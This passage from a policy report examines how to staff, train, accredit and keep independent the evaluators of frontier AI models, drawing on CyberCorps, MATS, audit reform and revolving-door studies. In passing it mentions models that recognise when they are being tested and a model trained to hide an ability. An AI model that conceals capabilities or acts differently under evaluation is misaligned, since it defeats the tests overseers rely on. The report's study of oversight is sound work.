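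Automatic release could reward people for not finding work. A scholar with a $300,000 offer from an AI company could apply half-heartedly to a few agencies, wait 18 months and keep a free degree. The programme office could prevent most of this by requiring scholars to record their applications and denying release to anyone who turned down a suitable offer. Checking these records would take staff time, but the office already reviews every scholar's job. NSF can also cancel obligations for extreme hardship, so it may be able to help some scholars without a new law. It granted seven full releases in eight years, which suggests that it would need clear instructions to use that power more widely.

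If jobs with more employers counted towards their service obligation, scholars would have somewhere to go during a federal freeze. OPM took a limited step in this direction when it pointed them to state, local, tribal and territorial governments, which already qualified. But the target of placing 70% of scholars in federal executive agencies leaves only 90 places elsewhere in a class of 300, so Congress would probably have to change it before most of a class could serve elsewhere. The university staff Crawford interviewed wanted NSF to judge their programmes by more than federal placements, which would remove one reason to steer students away from other public work.

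Government contractors are the obvious next candidates, since they do much of the same cybersecurity work. Counting those jobs would cost the Treasury nothing extra, but taxpayers would be paying to train staff for private firms, and agencies would lose some of the graduates the programme was meant to supply. A narrower rule could count contractor jobs only while a freeze lasts. University research is another option. One participant got permission to do research at their university instead of taking a government job, but offering this to hundreds of people would be expensive unless universities had money to pay them.

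OPM chose to defer the students' obligations, which is the cheapest remedy for the government. Some students had asked for 12-month extensions themselves. A deferment prevents an immediate debt and only delays the service the government is owed. But the student's obligation remains and can become more expensive. If she never finds a qualifying job, another year adds nearly $11,000 in interest to a $136,000 scholarship. She also has to compete with the next class for the same vacancies. An organiser of the scholars' group told CyberScoop that deferments would "do little to help our situation" because the main obstacle was the lack of federal hiring.

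Pausing the deadline makes sense during a short shutdown, and the pause should start automatically so that students don't have to wait for a promise. But it is a poor response to a freeze that lasts for years. A fair contract would pause the deadline while hiring is frozen and release the scholar if she still had no suitable offer after, say, another year of searching. The government would then have a financial reason to hire her before that date.

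### Counting posts for AI evaluators

CyberCorps graduates have found work at more than 300 public bodies, laboratories and universities. An AI evaluation scholarship would depend on far fewer employers, and CAISSI, the most obvious one, is small.

If CAISSI had 40 technical posts and four-year terms, as in the earlier turnover example, it would have ten vacancies a year, and perhaps three of them could go to new graduates. The whole Commerce Department has hired roughly three CyberCorps scholars a year since the first class graduated. The table compares two sizes of scholarship, assuming CAISSI is the only employer.

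| Scholarship size | Graduates over two years | Without a post if hiring is normal | Without a post if hiring stops for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 graduates a year | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 10 graduates a year | 20 | 14 | 17 |

The larger scheme fails even without a hiring freeze. The smaller one works in normal times, but a single bad year leaves half its graduates without a job. It took a government-wide policy change to cause a backlog at CyberCorps, but a new director or a late budget could cause one in a scheme built around one centre.

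Other agencies could take some of these graduates. The NSA and the Energy Department's laboratories have long hired scholars, and Trump's order on annual hiring plans exempts national security posts, which should make those posts safer when the government cuts hiring generally. But a graduate who defends a military network has not joined the evaluation workforce, even if she has met her obligation. A scheme's designers should therefore count evaluation posts separately from other jobs that satisfy the contract.

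They should also count the posts before awarding the scholarships. Crawford similarly warned that funding more doctoral students through CyberCorps might be a mistake without knowing how many the government wanted. NSF estimated that agencies would need at least 400 AI graduates in 2028, but that figure covers every kind of federal AI work, so it gives little indication of how many could become evaluators.

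A small scheme can afford to protect its students much better. Three two-year scholarships at $136,000 each would cost $408,000, about 4% of CAISSI's $10 million appropriation for fiscal 2026. If the government had no jobs for an entire year's graduates and released them from their obligations, it would lose at most that amount, before interest. CAISSI could agree to reimburse NSF whenever it withdrew a promised post. The money would only move from one part of the government to another, but the centre would have to weigh the cost before withdrawing a post.

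## Training, accrediting and assigning evaluators

A scholarship can pay for a degree in machine learning or cybersecurity, but few degrees cover how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities. People learn that in short courses, in research fellowships and on the job. No authority checks what they have learned, and AI companies mostly choose their own evaluators.

### How people learn the work

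One of the main training routes is MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), a nonprofit fellowship with offices in Berkeley and London. Fellows spend ten to twelve weeks on a research project under a mentor. The programme had 98 fellows and 57 mentors in summer 2025, according to MATS's *Summer 2025*, and planned for 120 fellows and 100 mentors a year later, according to MATS's *Summer 2026*. It is also moving to three intakes a year, which at 120 fellows each would be 360 people, about ten times METR's staff in August 2026. But the fellows are spread over seven tracks, including theory, policy and founding new organisations, so probably only a minority learn to evaluate models.

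ARENA (the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator) is a five-week course in London with one week on evaluations. Participants practise working out how a model could cause harm, writing tests and running them on AI agents. ARENA reports that 26 people finished the course in June 2026, and that their confidence in evaluating language models rose from 3.7 to 7.3 out of ten. People tend to rate themselves generously after a course they enjoyed, so the rise is weak evidence of skill. Six of the 26 had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up, but all had received their offers before the course began.

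Both programmes turn away nearly everyone who applies. ARENA made 30 offers from 571 applications. MATS made about 120 from roughly 2,200 for summer 2026, according to an analysis of MATS admissions. Many of those rejected may have been unsuitable, but plenty of people clearly want to enter the field, and there are too few experienced people to teach them.

Grants pay for most of this training. Coefficient Giving, the foundation that also funds many of the Horizon fellowships, has supported both MATS and ARENA. MATS now offers each fellow $19,200, another $24,000 to spend on computing, and free housing and food, so people without savings can afford to take part. But relying on these grants also gives one foundation a good deal of influence over who enters the field, and adds to the problem of shared funders that Bak-Coleman raised.

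Some skills are hard to teach in a classroom, such as telling whether a low score reflects a weak model or a weak test. People learn these by working alongside someone who already has them. MATS places some fellows with research groups at organisations such as UK AISI and offers some of them another six months or more. This is about as close as the field comes to a formal apprenticeship. LASR Labs, a London research programme, says many of its alumni have also continued working with their supervisors.

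People outside these programmes can use free tools. UK AISI's Inspect software comes with many public benchmarks, so a student can rerun a published test at home. The institute has also released an Engineering Playbook. A self-taught engineer can show an employer the work she has done with free tools, but the tools don't check whether she has interpreted her results correctly.

### Where the graduates go

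MATS reports that 75% of the people who finished before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. LASR Labs reports 90% for AI safety and security. Both figures include safety staff at frontier companies, so neither shows how many graduates became independent evaluators. An earlier MATS advertisement likewise gave only a combined figure of more than 200 alumni working at a group of employers that included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as UK AISI, METR and Apollo Research.

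Some figures separately count people who make AI more capable. Richards describes a 2024 survey in which one of 72 early MATS alumni worked on AI capabilities. Fewer than half of the alumni answered, and those who had moved into capabilities work may have been less willing to say so. MATS later disclosed that two alumni were working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at Anthropic. A more recent informal estimate puts about 4.5% of fellows, or around 30 people, at frontier companies outside the safety teams. The total share at frontier companies must be higher, perhaps much higher, because safety teams are an obvious destination for people with this training.

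A safety job at OpenAI and one at METR are very different outcomes for evaluator independence. A funder that wants more independent evaluators should therefore ask training programmes which employers their graduates work for, both straight after the programme and some years later.

The companies also help with the training, as MATS's mentors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When the programme asked alumni how it had helped them, 32 named research or technical skill, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor, according to the MATS analysis. So MATS works partly as a credential, and some of the people who vouch for new evaluators work for companies those evaluators may have to judge. This is hard to avoid in such a small field, but it is one reason to want a credential that doesn't depend on company employees.

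### Certifying people and accrediting organisations

Certification formally recognises that an individual has a stated set of skills. Accreditation is an authority's formal recognition that an organisation is competent to carry out evaluations. Besides having skilled staff, an organisation must protect unreleased models from theft, keep records and deal with conflicts of interest. An organisation with insecure servers should not get access to a model that can write cyberattacks, however many certified engineers it employs.

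Some certificates already exist, but they weren't designed for frontier evaluation. IEEE, an engineers' professional body, charges new lead assessors $999 a year for a licence to assess AI products under its ethics scheme. *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that the American accountants' institute (AICPA) and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company launched a joint scheme in October 2026. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of how a company protects data, with quarterly technical tests of the company's AI agents. The scheme certifies AI systems rather than people, and covers risks to business. Its certificate would help a bank choose a chatbot, but would provide little evidence about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

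Accreditation is common in other kinds of testing. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service checks testing laboratories in many industries. It has formed a consortium with the testing companies' trade body to bring similar checks to AI, according to IAF, an international association of accreditation bodies. California's new standards and registry for evaluators are the nearest equivalent for frontier AI in American law.

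A White House accord of 29 September 2026 made these gaps more pressing. It calls on AI developers to bring in outside auditors or evaluators but does not cover their qualifications or conflicts of interest, so a company can hire whomever it likes. Desai (2026), who runs a firm that sells accredited assessments and would profit from stricter rules, argues in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise through assessments of very different quality.

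In September 2025, the British government's technology department published a roadmap for building a profession in third-party AI assurance, which means checking AI systems and the claims made for them. The department favoured starting with the people who do this work, because the technical standards needed to accredit firms were still immature. It promised to convene a consortium of professional and standards bodies to write a voluntary code of ethics and a framework of the skills needed for the work. Certification or registration of individuals could follow. The department also promised £11 million for new assurance methods.

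It is not clear how far work on the code and the skills framework has progressed. British evaluators still need no certificate or registration to practise. The plan also covers far more than frontier AI, including checks on whether a recruitment tool discriminates. A general certificate in AI assurance would need a specialist branch before an employer could learn much from it about someone's ability to test for dangerous capabilities.

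### The July 2026 guidance

The nearest thing to an official syllabus is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government AI institutes in nine countries and the EU. The guide is for outside evaluators who run existing tests that software can mark.

Evaluators should begin by writing down why they are testing the model and exactly what they want to measure. They then look for a benchmark that measures it, checking whether the best models already score too highly for the benchmark to distinguish between them and whether a model might have seen the questions during training. Next they set the procedure, including the prompts, settings and scoring rules. They experiment to draw out the model's full ability, write and run the code, and look for bugs. If another AI model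 marks the answers, they compare a sample of its marks with human judgements.

The guide's advice is sensible and would prevent many beginners' mistakes. But it doesn't cover how to build new tests, interpret results, attack safeguards, run human uplift studies or test how a model tends to behave, and it leaves out most of what is specific to testing agents. Someone who followed it perfectly could still be unprepared to interpret results like those METR got from GPT-5.6 Sol. The network intends to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

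### The clearinghouse proposal

Better training would not change who picks the evaluator. *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*, part of a report by NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, recorded the worry that companies can capture the auditors they hire. The more recent *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a Federation of American Scientists policy memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh (28 September 2026), would take the choice of evaluator away from companies.

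In their memo, Garcia and Siegel Singh object that AI safety claims rest on tests by the companies or by vendors the companies select. They overlook the testing by UK AISI and CAISI, although both rely on the companies for access. They also argue that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. They propose leaving the evaluations to private organisations, with a federal clearinghouse overseeing them.

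The clearinghouse would first accredit evaluators against minimum standards. AI companies that chose to take part would pay a fee to support the accredited evaluators and help new ones get started. When a company needed an audit, the clearinghouse would assign it an accredited evaluator. OpenAI, for example, would pay the fee without knowing whether METR, Apollo Research or a newcomer would examine its next model.

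Having the clearinghouse assign evaluators would do the most for their independence, because they would depend less on a company's goodwill for their next job. An evaluator who wrote a damning report on OpenAI could still expect to be assigned another model, whether from OpenAI or another company. But a company could punish her by giving her less access next time, so companies would keep much of their influence unless the clearinghouse also set the terms of access.

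The opt-in fee is a weaker part of the plan. A company that expected a bad report or disliked the cost could stay out, and its models might be the ones most in need of testing. Companies need a reason to join. Fathom campaigns for a similar voluntary scheme, and its *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes how companies that join would gain a trusted mark and clearer legal standing. A legal benefit might well attract companies, but a lax evaluator could then help a company escape blame for harm.

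Neutral assignment also requires enough evaluators to choose from. Suppose six accredited organisations can test for biological risks, but two are busy and two more employ people who recently left the company under review. The clearinghouse would have two left to choose from, and might have only one if it also barred whoever did the previous review. In the early years, the clearinghouse would therefore spend much of its effort finding and training evaluators.

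### Lessons from a pooled fund and from financial auditing

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) proposed that frontier companies pay for evaluations without choosing the evaluators. Companies would pay into a common fund run by an independent nonprofit, and the fund would select and pay the evaluators. It would set entry criteria, such as experience in red teaming and good security, and would rotate evaluators so that none worked with the same company for too long. Evaluators would have a protected way to report interference. Formal accreditation would come later, once there were standards to base it on.

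Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, a contribution that Koivula and Tlaie put at about $10 million to $50 million. Even $10 million would equal CAISSI's entire appropriation for fiscal 2026. Five companies paying that much would raise $50 million a year. If each company had one model, the Massachusetts bill would require about 20 audits and risk evaluations, so there would be about $2.5 million for each.

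Capital spending is a poor basis for the charge, though, because some AI companies rent much of their computing power, and the chips they use count as the owner's capital spending. A levy on computing used to develop models, whether owned or rented, would be fairer. Koivula and Tlaie also suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the frontier companies' industry body, could start the fund. It could probably act faster than Congress, but contributions would be voluntary, so companies could stop paying after an unwelcome report.

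Both proposals borrow from financial auditing. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, millions in consulting fees. Congress responded in 2002 by creating the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a private nonprofit that can approve auditing standards and inspect and punish audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints its five members, according to Gunderson Dettmer's *A New Day at the PCAOB*.

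| | US financial audit since 2002 | Proposed clearinghouse | Proposed pooled fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides which firms may do the work | PCAOB, which registers them | Clearinghouse | Fund at first, accreditors later |
| Who pays | The audited company | AI companies that opt in | AI companies, with some donations |
| Who chooses the auditor or evaluator | A committee of the company's board | Clearinghouse | Fund |
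| Who oversees them | PCAOB | Clearinghouse, with government oversight | The nonprofit that runs the fund |

Congress let companies keep choosing and paying their own auditors, but it gave the job of choosing to board members who are independent of management. The AI proposals for neutral assignment would go further than this reform, which they take as a model. Auditing therefore provides no evidence on whether neutral assignment works, though it does provide plenty of evidence on inspection.

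The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) reports that in 26% of the Big Four audits inspected in 2022 and 2023, the firm had not gathered enough evidence for its opinion. Senators Warren and Whitehouse complained of deficiencies in 46% of inspected audits in a year when the board looked at more than 200 firms. Inspectors pick many audits because they look risky, so these rates overstate the problem across all audits. Even so, qualified accountants in registered firms often did inadequate work, two decades after the reform. The public knows this because the PCAOB must publish a report on each inspection. There is no comparable failure rate for AI evaluations.

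More recently, the overseer itself has come into question. Under President Trump, the SEC replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. The new chair had spent 40 years at Ernst & Young, one of the Big Four. For 2025 inspections, the Big Four's deficiency rate fell to 8%, from 20% the year before. The CLS Blue Sky Blog post puts the odds of so large a fall happening by chance at one in 14,000. Auditors may have improved, as they had in earlier years, but the post's author suspects that the board or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. Outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right because the process is confidential.

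A federal clearinghouse would be open to the same kind of pressure, and CAISSI's changes of leadership in 2026 suggest that the pressure could come quickly. Fixed terms for the clearinghouse's board and a duty to publish inspection results would help, though neither fully protected the PCAOB. Congress could also require the clearinghouse to publish its inspectors' draft findings next to the final ones, so that anyone could see what the board had removed.

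### Whether it is too early for entry rules

Critics of accreditation can fairly ask what an accreditor would examine. The Center for Democracy and Technology writes in *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) that it is still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their designers intend. The Frontier Model Forum says there are no technical standards for testing frontier capabilities, so evaluators design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. The Forum's members have an interest in light regulation, but METR's three very different time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol support the point.

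An exam could also do harm. Someone who qualified by running question sets might know nothing about models that recognise when they are being tested. If the rules listed approved methods, evaluators might stick to them for legal safety after better ones had appeared. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that evaluation has to be repeated because an AI model's answers vary from one run to the next and the model itself changes. Several generations of models would appear before a five-year certificate expired.

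Entry rules can protect established firms too. Koivula and Tlaie would require a record in red teaming, which a new organisation can't build until someone hires it. Under such a rule, Apollo Research, which MATS alumni helped to found, might not have qualified in its first year. Financial auditing is a discouraging example. The Big Four accounting firms audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market by value. The size of their clients explains part of this concentration, but heavy compliance costs also favour large firms.

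These are good arguments against fixing test methods in law, but they are weaker against rules on conduct. Desai wants assessors to disclose commercial ties before they start, document how they manage conflicts, explain their methods and submit to independent quality review. An evaluator could follow these rules whether she was running a multiple-choice test or watching an agent attack a simulated network. In either case, she could also keep full transcripts, report bad results and refuse to judge safeguards she helped design. AEF-1 takes a similar approach, and the British plan lists a code of ethics among its first tasks.

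Conduct rules don't screen out honest evaluators who are bad at the job. An accreditor could test competence without prescribing a method. It could train a model to hide a particular ability and give the applicant two weeks to find it. A talented new firm could pass such a test even if an established firm with outdated methods failed. Details of old models would leak, so the accreditor would have to build new ones regularly, which would be expensive.

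Each accreditation could also cover only one kind of evaluation and expire after a year or so. An organisation might qualify first for automated tests of the kind in the July 2026 guide, and later for evaluations of agents or biological risks. The clearinghouse could pair a newcomer with an experienced evaluator for the newcomer's first few assignments. The newcomer would build a record, and its staff would learn the parts of the work that courses can't teach.

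## What job moves do to evaluators' judgement

Neutral assignment would stop a company from picking its own evaluator, but the evaluator might still hope to work there, or may already have worked there. No study seems to have tested whether this distorts AI evaluators' judgement. Economists have studied the same question for bank regulators, government lawyers, credit-rating analysts and patent examiners, with mixed results.

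### Competing predictions

Suppose a researcher at CAISSI is testing an OpenAI model and would like a job at OpenAI. She might understate an alarming result to stay on good terms with the company. deHaan, Koh and colleagues (2014) call this "rent seeking" in *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* Or she might look for flaws that OpenAI's own staff missed, to show the company she is a good tester, which the paper calls the "human capital" hypothesis.

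*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) describes "regulatory schooling", the possibility that regulators favour complicated rules because companies will later pay for people who understand them. An evaluator who helps write an elaborate testing standard could likewise sell her knowledge of it to the companies that have to meet it.

A past job can also improve or impair an evaluator's judgement. An engineer who left Anthropic for METR might trust her old colleagues' explanations too readily, or she might know which internal records to ask for.

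Bias can also develop in people who don't want a company job. Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) deal constantly with the lawyers who defend companies and rarely with those who sue on behalf of investors, so they may come to share the defence lawyers' hostility to investor lawsuits, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. AI evaluators also meet often with company staff, usually with nobody there to represent the people a dangerous model might harm.

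| Mechanism | What the data should show |
|---|---|
| Going easy to get a job | Leniency towards the future employer, strongest just before the overseer leaves |
| Showing skill to get a job | Overseers who leave for industry are stricter or more accurate than colleagues, and improve when industry is hiring |
| Favouring complicated rules | More overseers leave for industry when enforcement is intense |
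| Loyalty to a former employer | Leniency towards that company only |
| Knowledge of a former employer | More problems found there than colleagues would find |
| Shared outlook | Leniency even among overseers who never change jobs |

Several of these can be true at once. An overseer might be strict in general to build a reputation, but lenient toward the one company she wants to join. A study that only compares people who leave with people who stay could miss this, so the most useful studies compare how the same person treats different companies. They also need some independent measure of the right answer, because a mild report is accurate if the model is safe.

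Evaluators can have a large financial incentive to be lenient. The engineer in the earlier four-year example would earn about $1.2 million more at a frontier company than at CAISSI's ordinary maximum. If a lenient report raised her chance of getting that job by five percentage points, it would be worth about $60,000. But a 5% chance of exposure would cancel that gain if exposure meant losing the same job. The incentive therefore depends as much on how easily outsiders can detect leniency as on how well the company pays.

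### Evidence from finance and patents

Lucca and colleagues collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for US bank regulators, and tracked when they changed jobs. If regulators won private-sector jobs by being lenient, fewer should leave for those jobs when enforcement is tough. The researchers counted severe enforcement actions, such as cease-and-desist orders, and found slightly more departures in the places and periods where these were common. Arrivals also rose, with an estimated effect about six times as large. They also cite Agarwal and colleagues (2014), who found that more state regulators left for the private sector if they had given banks harsher ratings.

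These results are weak evidence against the idea that regulators simply trade leniency for jobs. A CV doesn't show how a regulator treated the bank that later hired her. Banks in trouble also need people who can explain what the regulator wants, so they might hire more former regulators after a crackdown whether or not those people had been strict. Lucca and colleagues themselves call the test somewhat naive.

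The CVs are better evidence about retention. About 88% of regulators who started in 1988 stayed for at least three years, compared with 64% of those who started two decades later. Regulators with postgraduate degrees stayed about two years less than others, and more regulators left during economic booms. A boom in AI probably puts similar pressure on evaluation bodies, and the revolving door could leave them short of experienced staff even if it biased nobody.

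deHaan and colleagues looked more closely at individual behaviour. They followed 336 SEC trial lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007, of whom 31% left for private law firms. The researchers measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether there were also criminal proceedings, and whether the SEC charged the company's chief executive. Lawyers who left for private firms had obtained higher damages than their colleagues but were otherwise no tougher.

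Lawyers who joined firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. Joining a firm at the 75th percentile of specialisation, rather than the median, was associated with 28% higher damages. Criminal proceedings were 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. But among lawyers who went to specialist firms, deHaan and colleagues found weaker enforcement on some measures if the lawyer worked in Washington, DC, or joined a firm with many former SEC staff. These lawyers' contacts inside the SEC may have been worth the most to employers.

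In a smaller sample of 195 lawyer-case pairs, lawyers who had joined the SEC from private firms got about the same results as the other lawyers. This gives little support to either the loyalty theory or the inside-knowledge theory, although a small sample could easily miss a modest effect.

The study's main weakness is that it covers only cases the SEC brought, while a lawyer could do a future employer a much bigger favour by dropping an investigation before anyone filed charges. Michael Smallberg, an investigator at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told The New York Times that his group had found contacts between current and former SEC staff long before cases reached litigation. deHaan and colleagues tried to address this weakness by examining cases with heavy media coverage, which would be harder to drop, and found no difference. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving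 Elites*, still judged the research on SEC staff moves inconclusive.

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street*, Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia (2016) studied analysts who left a rating agency to work for a company they had rated. They compared these analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies, because the other agencies should also have noticed if a company's finances had improved. The departing analysts inflated their future employers' ratings before they left, but not those of the other companies they rated. This is close to what the rent-seeking theory predicts.

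Kempf (2019), in *The Job Rating Game*, found evidence for both sides. She linked the careers of 245 analysts at the rating agency Moody's to 24,406 ratings of securitised debt (loans bundled together and sold to investors) issued between 2000 and 2009. Of the analysts, 27% later joined a prestigious investment bank that put together deals Moody's rated, and 13% joined one whose deals they had rated personally. Kempf measured each rating's accuracy by how much a separate team at Moody's later corrected it. Analysts who were one standard deviation more accurate than average were 78% more likely to get a job at one of these banks, a difference of 5.5 percentage points.

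This could mean that banks hire the ablest people. To test whether the prospect of a bank job also made analysts work harder, Kempf compared each analyst's work when the chances of getting one were better and worse. Indicators of those chances included banks' demand for staff and whether analysts who had started in the same year, but rated other products, were leaving for banks. When the likelihood of being hired rose by one standard deviation, accuracy improved by 38% to 44%.

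She also found that optimism about a particular bank's deals made that bank more likely to hire an analyst, though general optimism did not help analysts get bank jobs. According to ProMarket's account of the study, analysts rated their future employers' securities less accurately in their last year at Moody's. The same career incentive therefore seems to have made analysts better at their jobs overall but less reliable about the bank that later hired them.

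Kempf compared analysts with colleagues at the same agency, though, so her results don't measure any leniency they all shared. Moody's gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the financial crisis, so the most accurate analysts may have been accurate only relative to a lenient group.

Evidence from the US patent office is more worrying. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann, in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), studied the examiners who decide whether an invention deserves legal protection. Examiners granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Much of this leniency extended to other firms they might have joined, so counting only the people who moved would understate the problem. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were actively hiring. It also led the office to issue lower-quality patents, judging by how often later patents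 cited them.

### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measured different things. Lucca and colleagues counted people leaving, while the rating and patent studies looked at how overseers treated particular employers. The jobs they studied also differ.

| Overseer | Likely industry employer | How errors come to light | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank regulator | One of many banks or other firms | Bank failures | Departures rise with enforcement |
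| SEC lawyer | Law firm that defends companies | Court results are public, but dropped cases are not | Mostly tougher |
| Analyst rating companies | A company she rates | Comparison with other agencies and the market | Lenient towards that company |
| Analyst rating securitised debt | Investment bank | Later corrections and losses | More accurate overall, but favours future employer |
| Patent examiner | Applicant or its law firm | Rarely, and often years later | Lenient towards future and possible employers |
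| AI evaluator | One of a few frontier companies | Sometimes after release, sometimes never | No comparable study |

The studies find leniency among rating analysts and patent examiners, who could do a direct favour for a company they might join. SEC lawyers had less opportunity to do this because they mostly left for law firms rather than for the companies they sued, and a firm that fights the SEC wants lawyers who know how to win cases.

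The chance that a mistake will be discovered also matters. At Moody's, a second team checked the ratings and investors eventually saw the losses, so an analyst could build a reputation for accuracy. A patent that an examiner should have refused usually goes unnoticed unless somebody disputes it in court. There are too few studies to say how much of the difference in results each of these factors explains.

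### Conditions in AI evaluation

The most troubling similarity between AI evaluation and credit rating or patent examination is that evaluators' likely future employers are few and easy to identify. METR has tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a member of its technical staff who wanted a job at a frontier company would probably end up at one whose models METR tests. However, evaluators work in teams, so one person can't easily soften a report unnoticed, and a company can't be sure whom to reward for a mild one.

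Some evaluation errors are discovered much sooner than others. If an evaluator wrongly reports that a model can't break into a certain kind of computer system, users or another evaluator may prove her wrong within weeks of release. If she wrongly reports that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, she may never be contradicted, because almost any estimate of the risk is consistent with no catastrophe happening. When results are as ambiguous as METR's three time-horizon estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, a biased evaluator could also choose a convenient one. METR published all three, which made such a choice much harder to hide.

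An evaluator also has discretion before any test begins. She can leave out a difficult test or accept a company's explanation for missing data, and readers won't see this in the published scores. Smallberg's objection to the SEC study applies here too.

Companies have good reason to hire strict testers, because a tester who privately reports a way round a model's safeguards helps the company improve its product. The vulnerabilities that OpenAI and Anthropic credited to UK AISI are good publicity for the people who found them. But companies are less likely to welcome a public conclusion that they shouldn't release a model, which may cost them a great deal of money. An ambitious evaluator could therefore be excellent at finding technical flaws but timid about saying what those flaws imply.

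Secrecy makes this worse. Kempf's analysts had an incentive to be accurate partly because others could see how accurate they were. When CAISSI stops publishing its reviews, its staff lose much of their chance to show outsiders their skill, but company employees still know which of them are pleasant to deal with. Publishing reviews therefore supports good judgement as well as recruitment.

A harsh report doesn't prove that an evaluator is independent. Ben Lourie (2014) found that stock analysts who went to work for a company they covered had, in the year before moving, set higher target prices for its shares and been more pessimistic about its competitors. An evaluator who wanted to join Anthropic could similarly be too hard on OpenAI.

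The small number of employers also makes it harder to design a ban on job moves. Sheila Bair, who once headed a US bank regulator, called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for financial institutions they had regulated, PBS reported. Kempf suggests that banning analysts only from joining entities they had recently rated would preserve more of their incentive to do good work than banning them from the whole industry. In banking, the narrower ban leaves many other employers. But an AI evaluator who had tested OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind models in the past two years would have few frontier companies left to join, so even the narrower ban would remove much of her incentive to impress them.

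### The record of moves in AI

The largest count of job moves covers officials in general. The Revolving Door Project, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in government, counted 98 senior staff from the Biden administration who had gone to the AI industry by 3 August 2026 (*Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*, 2026). By mid-September, it had counted more than 100.

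The project defines the AI industry broadly, including chip makers, lobbying groups, consultancies with AI clients and venture capital firms that prominently invest in AI start-ups, as well as companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. It searched specifically for former officials in such jobs, so its total doesn't show what share of Biden's senior staff joined the industry. Pirate Wires, a technology publication, reported that most of his top AI officials had gone to universities and think tanks. That can be consistent with the project's total, because the tracker covers staff from across the government, many of whom had little to do with AI policy. The project acknowledges that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out some officials who had planned to stay.

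People move into government from industry too. Common Dreams describes a separate tracker, by the same group, of people in the Trump administration with industry ties. It includes Scott Kupor, the head of OPM, previously a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In July 2026, Robles, DiMolfetta and Kelley (2026), in *Greg Barbaccia to return to Palantir after leaving government*, reported that Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, was going back to the data and AI company where he had worked before joining the government.

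Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* looked at 27 former federal chief AI officers, who manage how agencies use AI, and found that the job mostly reinforced their existing careers instead of redirecting them. Officials can still move to industry while doing similar work. Travis Hoppe, the first chief AI officer at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, left after 15 years in federal service and now has the same title at GroundVue, a private company, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *A Former CDC AI Chief’s Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government*.

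None of these people tested frontier models for a living. There seems to be no full count of evaluators' job moves, but official announcements, press reports and people's own accounts document some prominent ones.

| Person | From | To |
|---|---|---|
| Beth Barnes | OpenAI | METR, which she founded after leaving in 2022 |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK AISI in 2024, then a new nonprofit in 2026 |
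| Jade Leung | OpenAI | The UK taskforce that became UK AISI, 2023 |
| Collin Burns | Anthropic | CAISI, for four days in April 2026 |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, then a research nonprofit | US AI Safety Institute in 2024, then the board of OpenAI's foundation in 2026 |
| Elizabeth Kelly | US AI Safety Institute | Anthropic, 2025 |

Four of the six moved from a company into evaluation and didn't go back, but this doesn't show that such moves are more common than moves the other way. Institutes announce well-known recruits, while a junior engineer's move to OpenAI may appear only on her CV. The training programmes' figures don't show which direction is more common either, because they count independent evaluators and company safety staff together.

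Kelly's case illustrates why a job move is not evidence of bias. She directed the US AI Safety Institute when it and its British counterpart published joint tests of an Anthropic model in November 2024 and an OpenAI model in December. She joined Anthropic in 2025. Showing favouritism would require evidence that the institute was easier on Anthropic than the results justified. Her new job is not such evidence, and two reports on different models are too few for a useful comparison.

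### What critics and defenders make of the moves

Critics see job moves as capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees. Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, calls the revolving door "another tool in the AI industry’s toolbox" for winning lax regulation and lucrative contracts. That argument is mainly about former officials using their contacts and knowledge on a company's behalf. Bak-Coleman's complaint about the AI Evaluator Forum is more relevant to evaluation, because it concerns people who are still judging companies.

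Critics can also fairly say that leniency is hard to prove. Frontier companies decide what evaluators can see and sometimes what they can publish, so outsiders rarely have enough information to check a judgement. If career ties counted only after someone found a corrupted report, they might never count. A tie to a company makes bias somewhat more likely, even if it doesn't prove that a particular evaluator is biased.

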